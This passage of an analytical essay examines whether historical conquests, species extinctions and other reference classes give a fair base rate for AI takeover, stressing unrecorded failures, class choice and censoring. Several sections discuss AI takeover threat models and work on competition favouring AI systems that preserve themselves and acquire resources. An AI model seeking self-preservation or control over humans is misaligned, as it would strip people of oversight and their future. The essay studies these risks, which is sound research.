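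Kokotajlo's point about the largest empires is stronger, because choosing cases by the size of the target does not select on the outcome. But two successes in two attempts are very little evidence about the success rate. Even if only 22% of such attempts succeeded, both would succeed about one time in 20. Outside the Americas, the same rule would include Ming China, one of the largest states in the world, whose fleet defeated the Portuguese, although they were not trying to conquer the country.

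The failures also help to test Kokotajlo's explanation of how the conquerors won. He thinks technology was only part of it and guesses that the rest was strategic and diplomatic cunning gained from experience. Pizarro, for example, could learn from Cortés. But de Soto had served under Pizarro and Alvarado under Cortés, so experience was not enough. Kokotajlo's discussion of Japan suggests that it may still have helped. When an American fleet arrived in the 1850s to force Japan to open its ports, the Dutch had already told the Japanese government about the expedition. No foreign power conquered Japan, though Kokotajlo doubts that good information was the main reason.

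Kokotajlo briefly considers whether the conquistadors were all just lucky, and whether an anthropic selection effect could explain their luck, since people can only observe histories that contain observers. He does not find this explanation plausible. A much more ordinary explanation is that people write more about the conquerors who won.

### The dispute about disease

In the comments on the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI risk, argues that Old World diseases, especially smallpox, were the main reason the American empires fell. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir around 1526 and set off the civil war that was underway when Pizarro arrived. Barnett adds that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no more advanced than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans, unlike Indigenous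 Americans, had immunity to these diseases. If Barnett is right, the precedent is more relevant to the danger of AI systems that engineer pandemics than to the danger of clever strategy.

Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success and made too little difference in the Americas. If a small force could defeat a region 10,000 times its size after disease had cut that region's strength by 90%, it could still defeat a healthy region 1,000 times its size. He later adds that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had found his main allies, and that the epidemic in Peru had largely passed when Pizarro arrived. He initially added a caveat limiting the essay's conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three history books.

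Barnett answers that Afonso mostly captured trading ports, and that a society that loses 90% of its people may lose its ability to act together. Another commenter identifies this as the crux. Kokotajlo assumes that losing 90% of a population removes about 90% of its power, while Barnett's view implies a loss of about 99.9%. On Barnett's assumption, the defeated region would have been only as powerful as a healthy one ten times the size of the attacking force.

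The commenter suggests surveying societies that lost 90% of their people. Kokotajlo proposes looking at Europe after the Black Death and predicts that small groups of outsiders mostly did not take over large regions there. Both proposals choose cases by what happened to the residents before contact, so they would include societies that nobody conquered. They are therefore better tests than another study of Cortés, though Kokotajlo notes that losses of 90% are probably very rare.

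Ertan and colleagues' dates allow a rougher comparison. By 1600, Europeans had colonised most countries in the Americas but very few elsewhere. Conquistadors could have been equally cunning anywhere, so this difference suggests that the condition of the residents mattered a great deal. The Americas differed in military technology as well as disease. Another commenter quotes a military historian who considers the technology gap so large that almost any advanced Old World army would probably have won. If so, Cortés and Pizarro are precedents for a newcomer with a large technological advantage, not the modest one that Kokotajlo describes.

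Kokotajlo says it would count against his view if Europeans had failed in Africa for ordinary military or political reasons rather than because of disease, since their victories in the Americas would then look more like a fluke. The defeats at Aden and off China were ordinary military failures, though they happened outside Africa.

Barnett's most useful contribution may be to accept that small groups with little advantage can take over large areas, while rejecting the claim that a small advantage is often enough by itself. He worries that readers will take the second claim from the essay. Three successful takeovers support the first claim, but testing the second also requires looking at attempts that failed.

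### Gorillas, chimpanzees and mice

The gorilla problem is an argument from the history of species. The ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage about 10 million years ago (Taipei Times, 2024). Humans then developed much larger brains and came to dominate the world, including the gorillas. Humans might put themselves in the gorillas' position by building machines more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith attributes versions of the argument to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

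Carlsmith considers the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. He notes that a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. His more important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while humans can control much of how they build AI.

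An argument from successes leaves out cases like the chimpanzee. If 100 species were ranked by intelligence, there would be 4,950 pairs of a cleverer and a less clever species, and humans would belong to only 99 of them. If humans controlled all 99 other species and no other species controlled any, the cleverer species would be in control in 2% of pairs. A defender could answer that the relevant step was the development of advanced technology, which only humans have achieved. The reference class then has one member and a success rate of 100%. Because the rate could be 2% or 100% depending on the reference class, the gorilla problem can't supply a base rate. It is still good evidence that a large difference in abilities can leave one species dependent on another's choices.

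Carlsmith assigns subjective probabilities to six premises rather than using past replacements as a base rate. The first premise is that powerful AI systems will be feasible, and the last is that their control over humanity would be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the total risk by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Another of Bostrom's stories is about sparrows that plan to raise an owl as their servant, and it implies that the plan will end badly for them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* counters that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. But the rivals that coexist today are those that have not eliminated each other, so counting only them would make coexistence look too safe. Censuses of surviving Amazonian societies have the same problem, because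 they leave out the societies that contact destroyed.

### Evolution as an explanation

Many arguments from evolution are about how an AI might come to oppose human wishes. The AI researcher Nate Soares, whom Barnett quotes in *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024), compares training an AI with the evolution of humans. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but the humans who evolved from them do not make this their overriding aim. Training might similarly produce a capable AI whose goals differ from those its developers wanted. The comparison has no bearing on whether such an AI would win.

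Barnett also quotes Quintin Pope's objection that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs. Each person learns throughout life, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then entering the modern one with fixed behaviour. Using human evolution as evidence also creates a selection problem, because it is one case in which evolution did not produce creatures that share its apparent aim. Estimating how often this happens would mean considering dogs and other animals that people have bred successfully for particular behaviour, too.

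Dan Hendrycks's 2023 work applies natural selection more directly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe it as examining how competition among AI developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. This argument is also about mechanism and does not depend on a sample of past conquests. But selection for a trait does not mean that any particular carrier will succeed, since most slightly favoured mutations die out while they are rare.

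A high failure rate among newcomers is not reassuring by itself, because newcomers can also lose to each other, as the yeast lineages did. If one AI system displaced another, the loser would count as a failed newcomer, but humans would be no safer.

### Who chooses the analogy?

Barnett argues more generally in *Against most AI risk analogies* that people choose these analogies for the image they evoke. For example, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might tear its owner's face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that misalignment is logically possible, but sees no reason to prefer it to the retriever as evidence that misalignment is plausible. He wants people to rely much less on analogies and to argue in detail about AI systems themselves.

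Barnett's critics doubt that this would remove the problem. He offers his own picture of the future, in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" and fill roles much like those of humans. He presents this as an illustration, not an argument, but one reader points out that it makes AI systems sound like children. Another responds that calling a forecast a straightforward extrapolation is reasoning by analogy "with extra steps", and that an explicit analogy at least makes the argument clear. Other readers propose using analogies to find hypotheses to test, or replacing single analogies with reference classes. A reference class requires the analyst to list cases, but the analyst can still choose a class that favours one answer.

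Audiences can also filter which comparisons get reported. In the discussion, Barnett recalls that readers of one forum objected far more when he compared AI to domesticated animals than he would expect if he compared it to aliens. He admits his memory may be unreliable. If he is right, comparisons that support the forum's prevailing view will circulate more widely than those that contradict it, even if each writer is honest.

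If a case has to end in takeover or serious harm to be listed, a longer list of precedents is no better than a short one as evidence of how often such outcomes occur. Writers have added the Norman conquest of England, the Manchu conquest of China, the Bolshevik seizure of power, the East India Company, rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes on Guam. Some include Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI in 2023, five days after its board dismissed him. These lists do show the variety of mechanisms. The Manchus entered Beijing with the help of a Ming general who needed an ally against rebels, while the East India Company gradually turned commercial power into government.

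Some familiar examples of past replacements are weak evidence even that AI takeover is possible, because AI takeover means lasting control. European rule in Africa did not last, and a coalition removed Napoleon from power.

### Is AI too different to compare?

Some people dismiss historical failures because they think AI differs in kind from every past newcomer. Governments and slaveholders controlled coerced populations for long periods, for example, but a superintelligent AI might be more capable than any of those populations and have stranger goals. Critics object that no evidence could count against this reply, because any obstacle that stopped an earlier newcomer can be dismissed by imagining an AI intelligent enough to overcome it. They think this premise explains why well-informed people with the same facts can give estimates of the risk as far apart as 1% and 50%.

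Defenders answer that some comparisons are uninformative. Electricity and television did not automate all human thinking, but they had no obvious way to do so, whereas AI does. For questions without close precedents, careful conceptual argument may be the best available method, though its answers will be uncertain.

Anyone who discounts de Soto's failure as evidence because AI is different should have a reason for still counting Cortés's success. One possible reason is that greater capability always improves a newcomer's chances. If Cortés could win with a modest advantage, an AI with a larger one should be able to win too. De Soto's failure would not rule out success by something more capable. Kokotajlo reasons partly in this way when he suggests that an AI would need to be only about as cunning, relative to its enemies, as the conquerors were relative to theirs.

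This argument is sound if capability decided the outcomes, but only a comparison of successes with failures can show whether it did. De Soto failed with a larger force than Pizarro's, which suggests that the residents' political organisation mattered too. The conquests provide little evidence about the effects of greater intelligence, because there is no reason to think that Pizarro was more intelligent than de Soto or the people either man attacked.

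### Competition models of humans and AI

A researcher can also model humans and AI directly with equations, without relying on the outcome of a past replacement. Lo and Zhao model two populations that affect each other's growth. An AI system can either help humans, which reduces its own replication, or use all its resources to replicate. From time to time, a shared failure hits all the systems of one lineage. Humans prefer to restore those that have helped them, so helping humans insures a system against these failures.

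Let p be the chance of such a failure in each AI generation, c the share of resources that helping costs, and q the accuracy with which humans direct their support to helpful systems. A is the ability of AI systems to recover by themselves and H the ability of humans to restore them. If humans provide no other rewards, selection favours a helpful share of

f = p/c − (1 − p)[(1 − q) + A/H]/(2q − 1)

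when the result lies between 0 and 1 and q is above one half. More frequent failures make help from humans more valuable, while a greater ability to recover without them makes it less valuable.

Humans may not survive even if AI is somewhat helpful. In one set of simulations, where p is 10%, c is 20% and q is 98%, at least 32% of AI activity must be helpful to keep the human population growing as AI becomes very abundant. The formula then requires A/H to be below 0.172, so humans must be at least 5.8 times as able to restore AI systems as the systems are to restore themselves.

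The model allows coexistence, the elimination of humans or the elimination of AI. If AI systems cannot recover without humans, they can't drive the human population to zero, because their population collapses as humans decline. If they can recover alone, the result may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao show two runs with identical parameters and starting populations. In one, five shared failures in the first human generation slowed AI growth enough for humans to survive, while in the other, only one failure occurred and humans declined towards zero. Helpfulness reached the required level in time in 52% of 1,000 runs.

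That 52% follows from the parameter values and starting populations that Lo and Zhao assumed for these simulations, so it is not a base rate counted from past contact events. They do relate the number of AI generations per human generation, 25 to 120, to real timescales, by assuming that a cycle of training and deployment lasts between three months and a year. The model is best read as an argument about mechanism, since it identifies conditions under which humans survive without estimating how likely those conditions are.

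Other recent models address narrower questions. *Serious Games* (2025) suggests treating competition between humans and AI for resources as a war of attrition, in which each side bears losses while it waits for the other to withdraw. One possible result is an agreement to share the resources. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) applies selection equations to people who do not use AI, people who use it to complement their skills and people who use it as a substitute. Substitute users can invade a population of complement users. The payoffs come from the paper's own simulation, and the competition is between ways of using AI, not between AI and humans.

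*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of AI systems whose attempts to add members can fail. In a population of N members, an attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new members for each existing one. A fraction μ disappears over the same period, so the population grows on average only if κp(N) is greater than μ. For example, if success adds one new member for every two existing ones and 5% disappear, attempts must succeed more than 10% of the time. Collaboration can raise the chance of success in larger populations, which creates a threshold size below which a population may die out under conditions in which a large one would grow. An analyst who studied only the populations that grew could miss this threshold.

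## What would a fair set of contact events do to the base rate?

To count fairly, an analyst must add the missing failures and decide which cases belong in the reference class. The second step can change the base rate several hundredfold. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) chose his cases openly enough for others to test his choices. He looked for past events that resembled the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI better than people at nearly all mental work, and calculated how often they led to extinction or what share of resources the newcomer came to control. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this for superhuman AGI, and calls his own rough and non-academic. Most of his data are about animals, inventions and governments, so the questions about his method are much the same today, despite the large advances in AI since 2023.

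### From 50% to 0.11%

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly arrived species that were much more capable than the species around them, of which humans are the clearest example. He estimates that 50% of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. He divides this figure by eight, the number of great ape species including humans, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. He also divides the 50% by 450, roughly the number of primate species.

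The table shows the results and his other measures of loss. For genera (groups of closely related species), he divides by the four great ape genera and the 72 primate genera.

| Loss attributed to humans | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
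| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Every row describes the effects of one species, so the columns differ only in how many other newcomers are included in the average. Across the first row, the estimate falls by a factor of 450 without any new evidence about what humans did.

Freitas-Groff also uses introduced mammals, because they suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem. Each introduced mammal predator raised a given island bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it. A broader estimate is that the average invasive mammal eventually causes the loss of 0.31% of species. These rates are per pair of newcomer and resident species, which suits this comparison because humanity is a single resident species.

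Freitas-Groff lists 17 figures for this class, 14 of them based on the effects of humans. He gives less weight to figures that largely repeat each other, but the class still contains much less independent evidence than the number of figures suggests. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's 300 examples have the same weakness because they come from one energy system.

### Do the other apes belong?

Suppose that a class contains m newcomers with a large advantage, which on average eliminate a share p of residents, and d newcomers without one, which eliminate none. The rate for the whole class is

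rate = mp/(m + d)

With m = 1 and p = 50%, the rate is 6.25% when d = 7 and 0.11% when d = 449. As d grows, the rate approaches zero whatever the value of p. Leaving out failures can push any success rate up to 100%, and a second error, diluting the reference class with cases that never had a chance of success, can push it towards zero.

Freitas-Groff includes the other apes and primates because they have sizable frontal lobes, are often cited as tool users, and roughly match in number the species whose brains are as large for their body size as a gorilla's. Their record, like Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice, is evidence that a species does not eliminate its neighbours just by being somewhat cleverer than them.

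Freitas-Groff asks about AGI that is already superhuman, so he needs evidence of what happened when a newcomer had a large advantage over the animals around it. Orangutans and the other non-human great apes never gained one, so they are evidence on the earlier question of whether a newcomer will get that far ahead at all. The 6.25% can be read as one-eighth times one-half, because one great ape species in eight gained a large advantage and that species eliminated half of the megafauna species. A forecaster who starts from 6.25% and then lowers it because AI may never become superhuman counts the same doubt twice.

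An analyst who removes the apes needs a measure of advantage that does not depend on the outcome, such as the complexity of a species' tools or the range of habitats it can occupy. If "large advantage" means whatever humans turned out to have, only humans qualify, and the class again consists of one success. An independent measure would probably exclude orangutans and include Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, who made stone tools and hunted large animals.

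Freitas-Groff leaves out the extinct toolmakers. He limits the class to living apes and primates to exclude very short-lived species, so every newcomer in it survived to the present. Adding the toolmakers would lower the average if they eliminated nothing, and could raise it if some of them helped wipe out other animals before modern humans arrived. Either way, they are more relevant to the question than most of the 450 primates.

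### Were mammoths typical residents?

The 50% also depends on which residents the analyst counts. Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* reviews the research on these extinctions and concludes that large, slow-breeding mammals were the most vulnerable. Human hunters only had to push a species' births below its deaths, and many species then dwindled over several thousand years. A class of megafauna therefore consists of the residents that were easiest to eliminate. The projected figure for all mammals is 16%, about a third as high.

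Humans did not cause all of the losses either. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, which attributes most extinctions in Australia and on islands almost entirely to humans, those in North America to humans with climate change as an aggravating factor, and most of those in Eurasia to climate change. Some of the 50% would probably have disappeared anyway. At the usual rate of about one extinction per species per million years, around 4% of species would go extinct over 40,000 years.

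Differences between continents are more informative than the overall average. By Freitas-Groff's figures, 62% to 80% of megafauna disappeared in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Eurasia and Africa. Steinhardt's explanation is that African and Eurasian animals had evolved defences over hundreds of thousands of years of living alongside humans or their predecessors. A fair class would have a separate rate for each group. This split does not select on the outcome, because we can establish how sudden an arrival was without knowing what died out afterwards.

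Freitas-Groff compares the sudden arrivals to a fast takeoff, in which AI abilities jump ahead before society can respond. The conclusion depends on whether that comparison holds. People have no experience of superhuman AI, just as the American mammoths had no experience of humans. But people can change laws and security practices within a few years, while a mammoth population could adapt only over many generations.

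Other differences also point in both directions. Steinhardt attributes humans' success as hunters partly to their ability to live almost anywhere, eat many foods and coordinate. The same abilities should make humans harder to eliminate than mammoths were. But *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* argues that direct competition raises the risk, since the losses seem to have been concentrated in large mammals that competed with humans. If AI systems competed with people for land and energy, humans might resemble the megafauna. The essay concludes from the extinctions that intelligent agents "can" outcompete others. This claim is only about possibility, so it doesn't depend on the total number of contact events.

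Steinhardt adds that most predators never eliminate their prey. Extinction usually requires a predator that can live on other food and enters an area where the prey have not adapted to it. Both conditions are visible at first contact, so an analyst could use them to decide which newcomers are eligible. For AI, the equivalent of being able to live on other food would be the ability to keep running without human help. The outcome of Lo and Zhao's model also depended on this ability.

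### A share of species is not a chance of takeover

The 50% is the fraction of resident megafauna species lost as a single newcomer, humans, expanded. It would equal humanity's chance of extinction only if humanity were like a megafauna species picked at random and AI were like the humans who arrived. The hundreds of losses are also not separate tests of what a superior newcomer does, because the same hunters, fires and changes in climate affected many species at once.

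A species can also survive but lose control of its future, as gorillas have. Freitas-Groff therefore estimated takeover separately, measuring it by the share of resources that a newcomer controls. He found that the choice of resource mattered as much as the choice of denominator. Humans use 50% of the world's land, but together with their domesticated animals and plants they make up only 0.016% of all living matter. For governments, one of his measures of control is the share of people who are citizens of a state, which is 99.9%, though very few of those citizens would say that their government has taken them over.

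A share of resources is also different from a probability. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of the economy, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of it. These futures are very different for the people living in them. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that some of his estimates are shares and others are probabilities. He also notes that takeover, as he defines it, could in theory increase human potential, so his figures are not directly comparable with estimates of AI takeover against human wishes.

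Combining all his classes, he arrives at the following ranges.

| Outcome | Full range | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 | 0.03% to 4% |
| Share of current human resources under AGI control | 5% to 60% | 16% to 26% |

The averages for extinction summarise the same data but differ by a factor of more than 100. The higher is an ordinary weighted average, and the lower is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the odds. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the ordinary average is 5% but the geometric mean is about 0.1%. A geometric mean can't include a zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure. The zero for introduced herbivores, for example, becomes 0.035%.

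The averages for resources must contain a mistake. In the class based on the automation of work, the fifty-year figures run from 34.3% to 69.3%, yet their weighted average is given as 30.5%. A weighted average cannot be lower than every number in it, so the pooled figure of 16% is probably too low.

### Rules for a fair class

An analyst can avoid many of these problems by settling a few questions, starting with which cases are eligible, before looking at how any case ended. For European expansion, a workable rule would be to include every expedition of at least 100 people that set out in a given period to take territory from an existing population. An archivist could apply this rule to lists of departures without knowing who came back. A rule that selected "famous conquests" would depend on the outcome, because those expeditions became famous by winning.

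The analyst also has to choose a unit to count, such as the expedition, the war or the region, because a count by region leaves out the three failed expeditions to southeastern North America. The best unit depends on the question. Counting expeditions helps predict whether a particular attempt will work, while counting regions helps predict whether residents will keep their independence in the long run.

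As the ape example shows, the analyst should not average together newcomers with very different advantages. Each newcomer's advantage should be measured at the time of contact. Cortés won over his local allies during the campaign, so counting them in his initial advantage would partly build the outcome into the definition.

A time horizon is also necessary, and it can be hard to transfer from one subject to another. Humans took thousands of years to eliminate the megafauna, so Freitas-Groff had to decide what fifty years of superhuman AGI would correspond to. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species, which reduces the fifty-year figures based on humans to zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that speed depends on the amount of computation, which leaves those figures unchanged. For a ten-year horizon, the computational assumption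 reduces the megafauna figures to 24.7% of their original values, so 67% becomes 16.5%. Fossil evidence cannot confirm these assumptions because they are about computers.

Partial outcomes need their own categories. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, separates extinction from an irrecoverable collapse that leaves some people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the permanent loss of people's ability to shape their future, and argues that a single probability of extinction is informative only if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. In Steinhardt's data, 11 events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. With an endpoint of 10% killed, the rate is about 0.2% a year.

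Finally, the analyst must use the reporting filter derived earlier to estimate how many failures are missing. One option is to start the data at the point where records become reasonably complete. Steinhardt found that recorded catastrophes increased in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Recorded famines also increased, although better farming should have made famines rarer, so he suspects that the overall increase reflects better reporting. Starting later reduces this bias but leaves fewer cases.

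### Three centuries without a result

The contest between the Spanish and the Mapuche began in about 1550. An analyst who stopped counting in 1590 would have seen a Spanish success, while one who stopped in 1650 would have seen a reversal. The Mapuche were still independent in 1800, and only Chile's occupation of the region by 1883 settled the outcome.

Censoring affects every count that ended before 1883. Recording the Mapuche as a failed conquest in 1800 treats a conquest that had not yet happened as one that never would. Dropping them because the contest was unfinished also biases the count, because it leaves only contests that finished quickly, most of which had a clear winner.

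A third option is to use the time that has passed. Suppose the chance of conquest is the same every year, at a rate h. The chance that no conquest happens in t years is then

e^(−ht)

With t = 250, any rate up to 1.2% a year leaves at least a 5% chance of no conquest. But at 1.2% a year, the chance of conquest in the next 83 years is 63%. So 250 years of successful resistance were compatible with both lasting independence and probable conquest within about a lifetime.

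For several cases, the yearly rate is the number of conquests divided by the total years residents were under threat. Suppose three contests ended in conquest after 2, 10 and 40 years, and a fourth was unsettled after 250. This gives three conquests in 302 years, or about 1% a year. The unfinished contest contributes its 250 years without counting as a success or a failure. But a single rate fits these four cases badly. The three conquests took 52 years in total, a rate of about 6% a year, so the analyst should check whether advantage differed between the cases before averaging them.

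The constant rate is also doubtful for the Mapuche, who faced a force of 150 Spaniards far from home in 1550 and a neighbouring state with a modern army in 1883. It may be more accurate to treat these as two contact events, since the newcomers had only a small advantage when they failed and a large one when they succeeded. The problem is worse for AI systems because their abilities can change greatly within a year.

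### Twelve ventures, counted six ways

Small samples need a method that does not turn three successes out of three into certainty. Freitas-Groff uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, also called a Jeffreys prior, for his estimates about inventions. It has the same effect on the average estimate as adding half a success and half a failure to the data. After k successes in n cases, the estimated chance of success is

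(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)

The AI Impacts essay has three cases, Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, and all three succeeded, so the estimate is 3.5/4, or 88%. The nine other ventures discussed earlier are Ayllón, Narváez, de Soto, Alvarado, the Welsers, southern Chile, Aden, the coast of China and inland Africa. None of these succeeded, if success means that the newcomers took their main target within ten years and the power that sent them still held it a century later. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.5/13, or 27%.

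The table rescores the same twelve ventures under other rules. The counts are illustrative. The ventures come from well-known histories, not a complete list, so none of the percentages measures how often expeditions succeeded.

| Way of counting | Successes | Cases | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three famous conquests | 3 | 3 | 88% |
| Twelve ventures, ten-year horizon | 3 | 12 | 27% |
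| Twelve ventures, followed to 1914 | 5 | 12 | 42% |
| Large advantage only, ten-year horizon | 2 | 8 | 28% |
| Large advantage only, followed to 1914 | 3 | 8 | 39% |
| Ten regions, followed to 1914 | 9 | 10 | 86% |

Following the ventures to 1914 changes the result only for the two contests that were still undecided, southern Chile and inland Africa. The other seven failures remain failures because those expeditions had already ended.

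"Large advantage" here means that the newcomers had steel weapons and horses and the residents had neither. This excludes Afonso, Aden, China and inland Africa. The stricter threshold hardly changes the success rate at the ten-year horizon. Hunger, disease and rival Spaniards defeated several expeditions that had a clear advantage in weapons. With only eight cases, this is weak evidence that weapons made little difference.

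The last row counts the regions that Europeans or their descendants had ruled at any time up to 1914, treating the three expeditions to southeastern North America as one case. China was the only exception, as the region containing Aden counts as ruled because Britain took Aden in 1839. The estimate returns to almost the same level as for the three famous conquests, even though the count now includes every venture. Switching from expeditions to regions and extending the horizon to 1914 together matter as much as omitting the failures. The high regional figure reflects repeated attempts by several countries over four centuries, so it is a poor guide to the chance that any one expedition would succeed.

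All of these estimates are uncertain. For three successes in three cases, the 95% range runs from 46% to almost 100%, and for three in 12, it runs from 8% to 53%. The ranges overlap slightly. They account for the small number of cases but not for unrecorded failures. If historians know of only half the failed ventures, there were about 18 failures rather than nine, and the 27% estimate falls to 16%.

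The prior has much more influence when a class contains no successes. Freitas-Groff counted technologies that people might once have feared would end humanity. None did, so his estimate for n cases is 0.5/(n + 1). His ten-year figure of 4.5% corresponds to ten categories of invention. When he counts individual inventions instead, the figure falls to 0.5%, which corresponds to about 91 inventions. With ten categories, a prior that adds one full success and one full failure would have given 8.3%. These estimates reflect the lack of evidence more than the danger, and Freitas-Groff says that the extinction estimates depend heavily on the prior.

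### Which class should a forecaster choose?

Analysts who follow every rule for building a class may still choose different classes. For example, superhuman AGI arguably belongs in each of Freitas-Groff's five classes for extinction.

| Reference class | Range of fifty-year estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived, more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
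| Products with serious defects | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Critics of this method call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's reference class with one of its own. For example, a reader of *Things usually end slowly* rejects past collapses as a guide to new risks and proposes looking instead at the growing power of human technology to cause damage.

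Some critics go further and deny that any class fits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no historical precedents or close analogies from which to infer the risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the process behind the new event resembles the one behind past events. An insurer's estimate for a driver might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past for the method to work. In their view, animal extinctions are no evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

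Narayanan and Kapoor are right that counting mammoths cannot settle whether AI will become superhuman. But the overall risk also depends on what happens to residents after a much more capable newcomer arrives, and past contacts provide some evidence about that. Their objection is therefore stronger against a single overall probability than against a conditional rate used as one part of an estimate. They also object only to using such numbers in public policy, not to forecasting as an academic activity.

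A forecast based on a large, well-documented class can still be unreliable if it goes far beyond the data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism over 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern held over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over seven more. Freitas-Groff's class of known threats includes a similar calculation for bioterrorism alone, which gives about 0.06% over 50 years. That is almost 200,000 times as high, although bioterrorism is only one kind of terrorism.

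Against the charge of reference class tennis, Freitas-Groff argues that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of frequencies can indicate a reasonable range. He adds that a list of classes shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He intends the numbers as a starting point for people to adjust using other arguments.

The reply about the spread is the weakest, because the spread depends on which classes the analyst thought of and how many versions of each they included. Fourteen variations on the human case will widen or narrow the range without adding historical evidence. But intuitive estimates, the alternative, are at least as unstable. titotal reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave members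 of the same sample examples of rare events and asked for odds of "1 in X", and the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

A later paper, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. Having the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened the uncertainty. Because the models learn from human writing, their agreement on a figure near 10% is not an independent count, and it has no denominator a critic could inspect.

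In his most useful reply, Freitas-Groff points out what each estimate relies on. Among his individual classes, only the share of megafauna that humans eliminated gives a chance of extinction in the middle or high double digits. Anyone who puts the risk at 50% on historical grounds therefore has to explain why AI would affect humans as humans affected the large animals of the Americas and Australia, rather than those of Africa. An estimate of 0.005% requires a reason to think that a system that can pursue goals is as unlikely to eliminate humanity as an asteroid is.

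## Does a lower rate per contact mean a lower risk of takeover?

Counting the failures usually lowers the estimated chance that a single contact ends in replacement. Any estimate of the total risk also depends on the number of future contacts, the size of the newcomers' advantage and whether some of the worst outcomes are missing from the record. People who worry about AI takeover can raise each of these points against a low base rate, and some reject base rates for this question altogether.

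### Many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 10% chance per attempt, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Keeping the total chance below 10% over 1,000 attempts would require a chance of less than about one in 9,500 per attempt. Because AI takeover means lasting control, humans would have to stop every attempt. Similarly, three Spanish expeditions failed in southeastern North America, but Europeans eventually colonised the region.

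This calculation assumes that the analyst knows p and that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that every attempt has a 0% chance of success in half of all possible worlds and a 20% chance in the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds can't exceed 50%, however many attempts there are.

| Number of attempts | Total risk if every attempt has a 10% chance | Total risk if the chance is 0% or 20%, equally likely |
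|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

The total in the last column can never exceed 50%, because in half of the worlds every attempt fails, however many there are. More generally, if all attempts share the same unknown chance of success, the total risk over several attempts is lower than it would be if that chance were known to equal its average.

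It also changes what we can infer from past failures. If every attempt has a known 10% chance, the next attempt still has a 10% chance after ten failures in a row. In the mixed case, ten failures make the 0% worlds much more likely, so the next attempt has only about a 2% chance, and the next twenty together have about a 10% chance.

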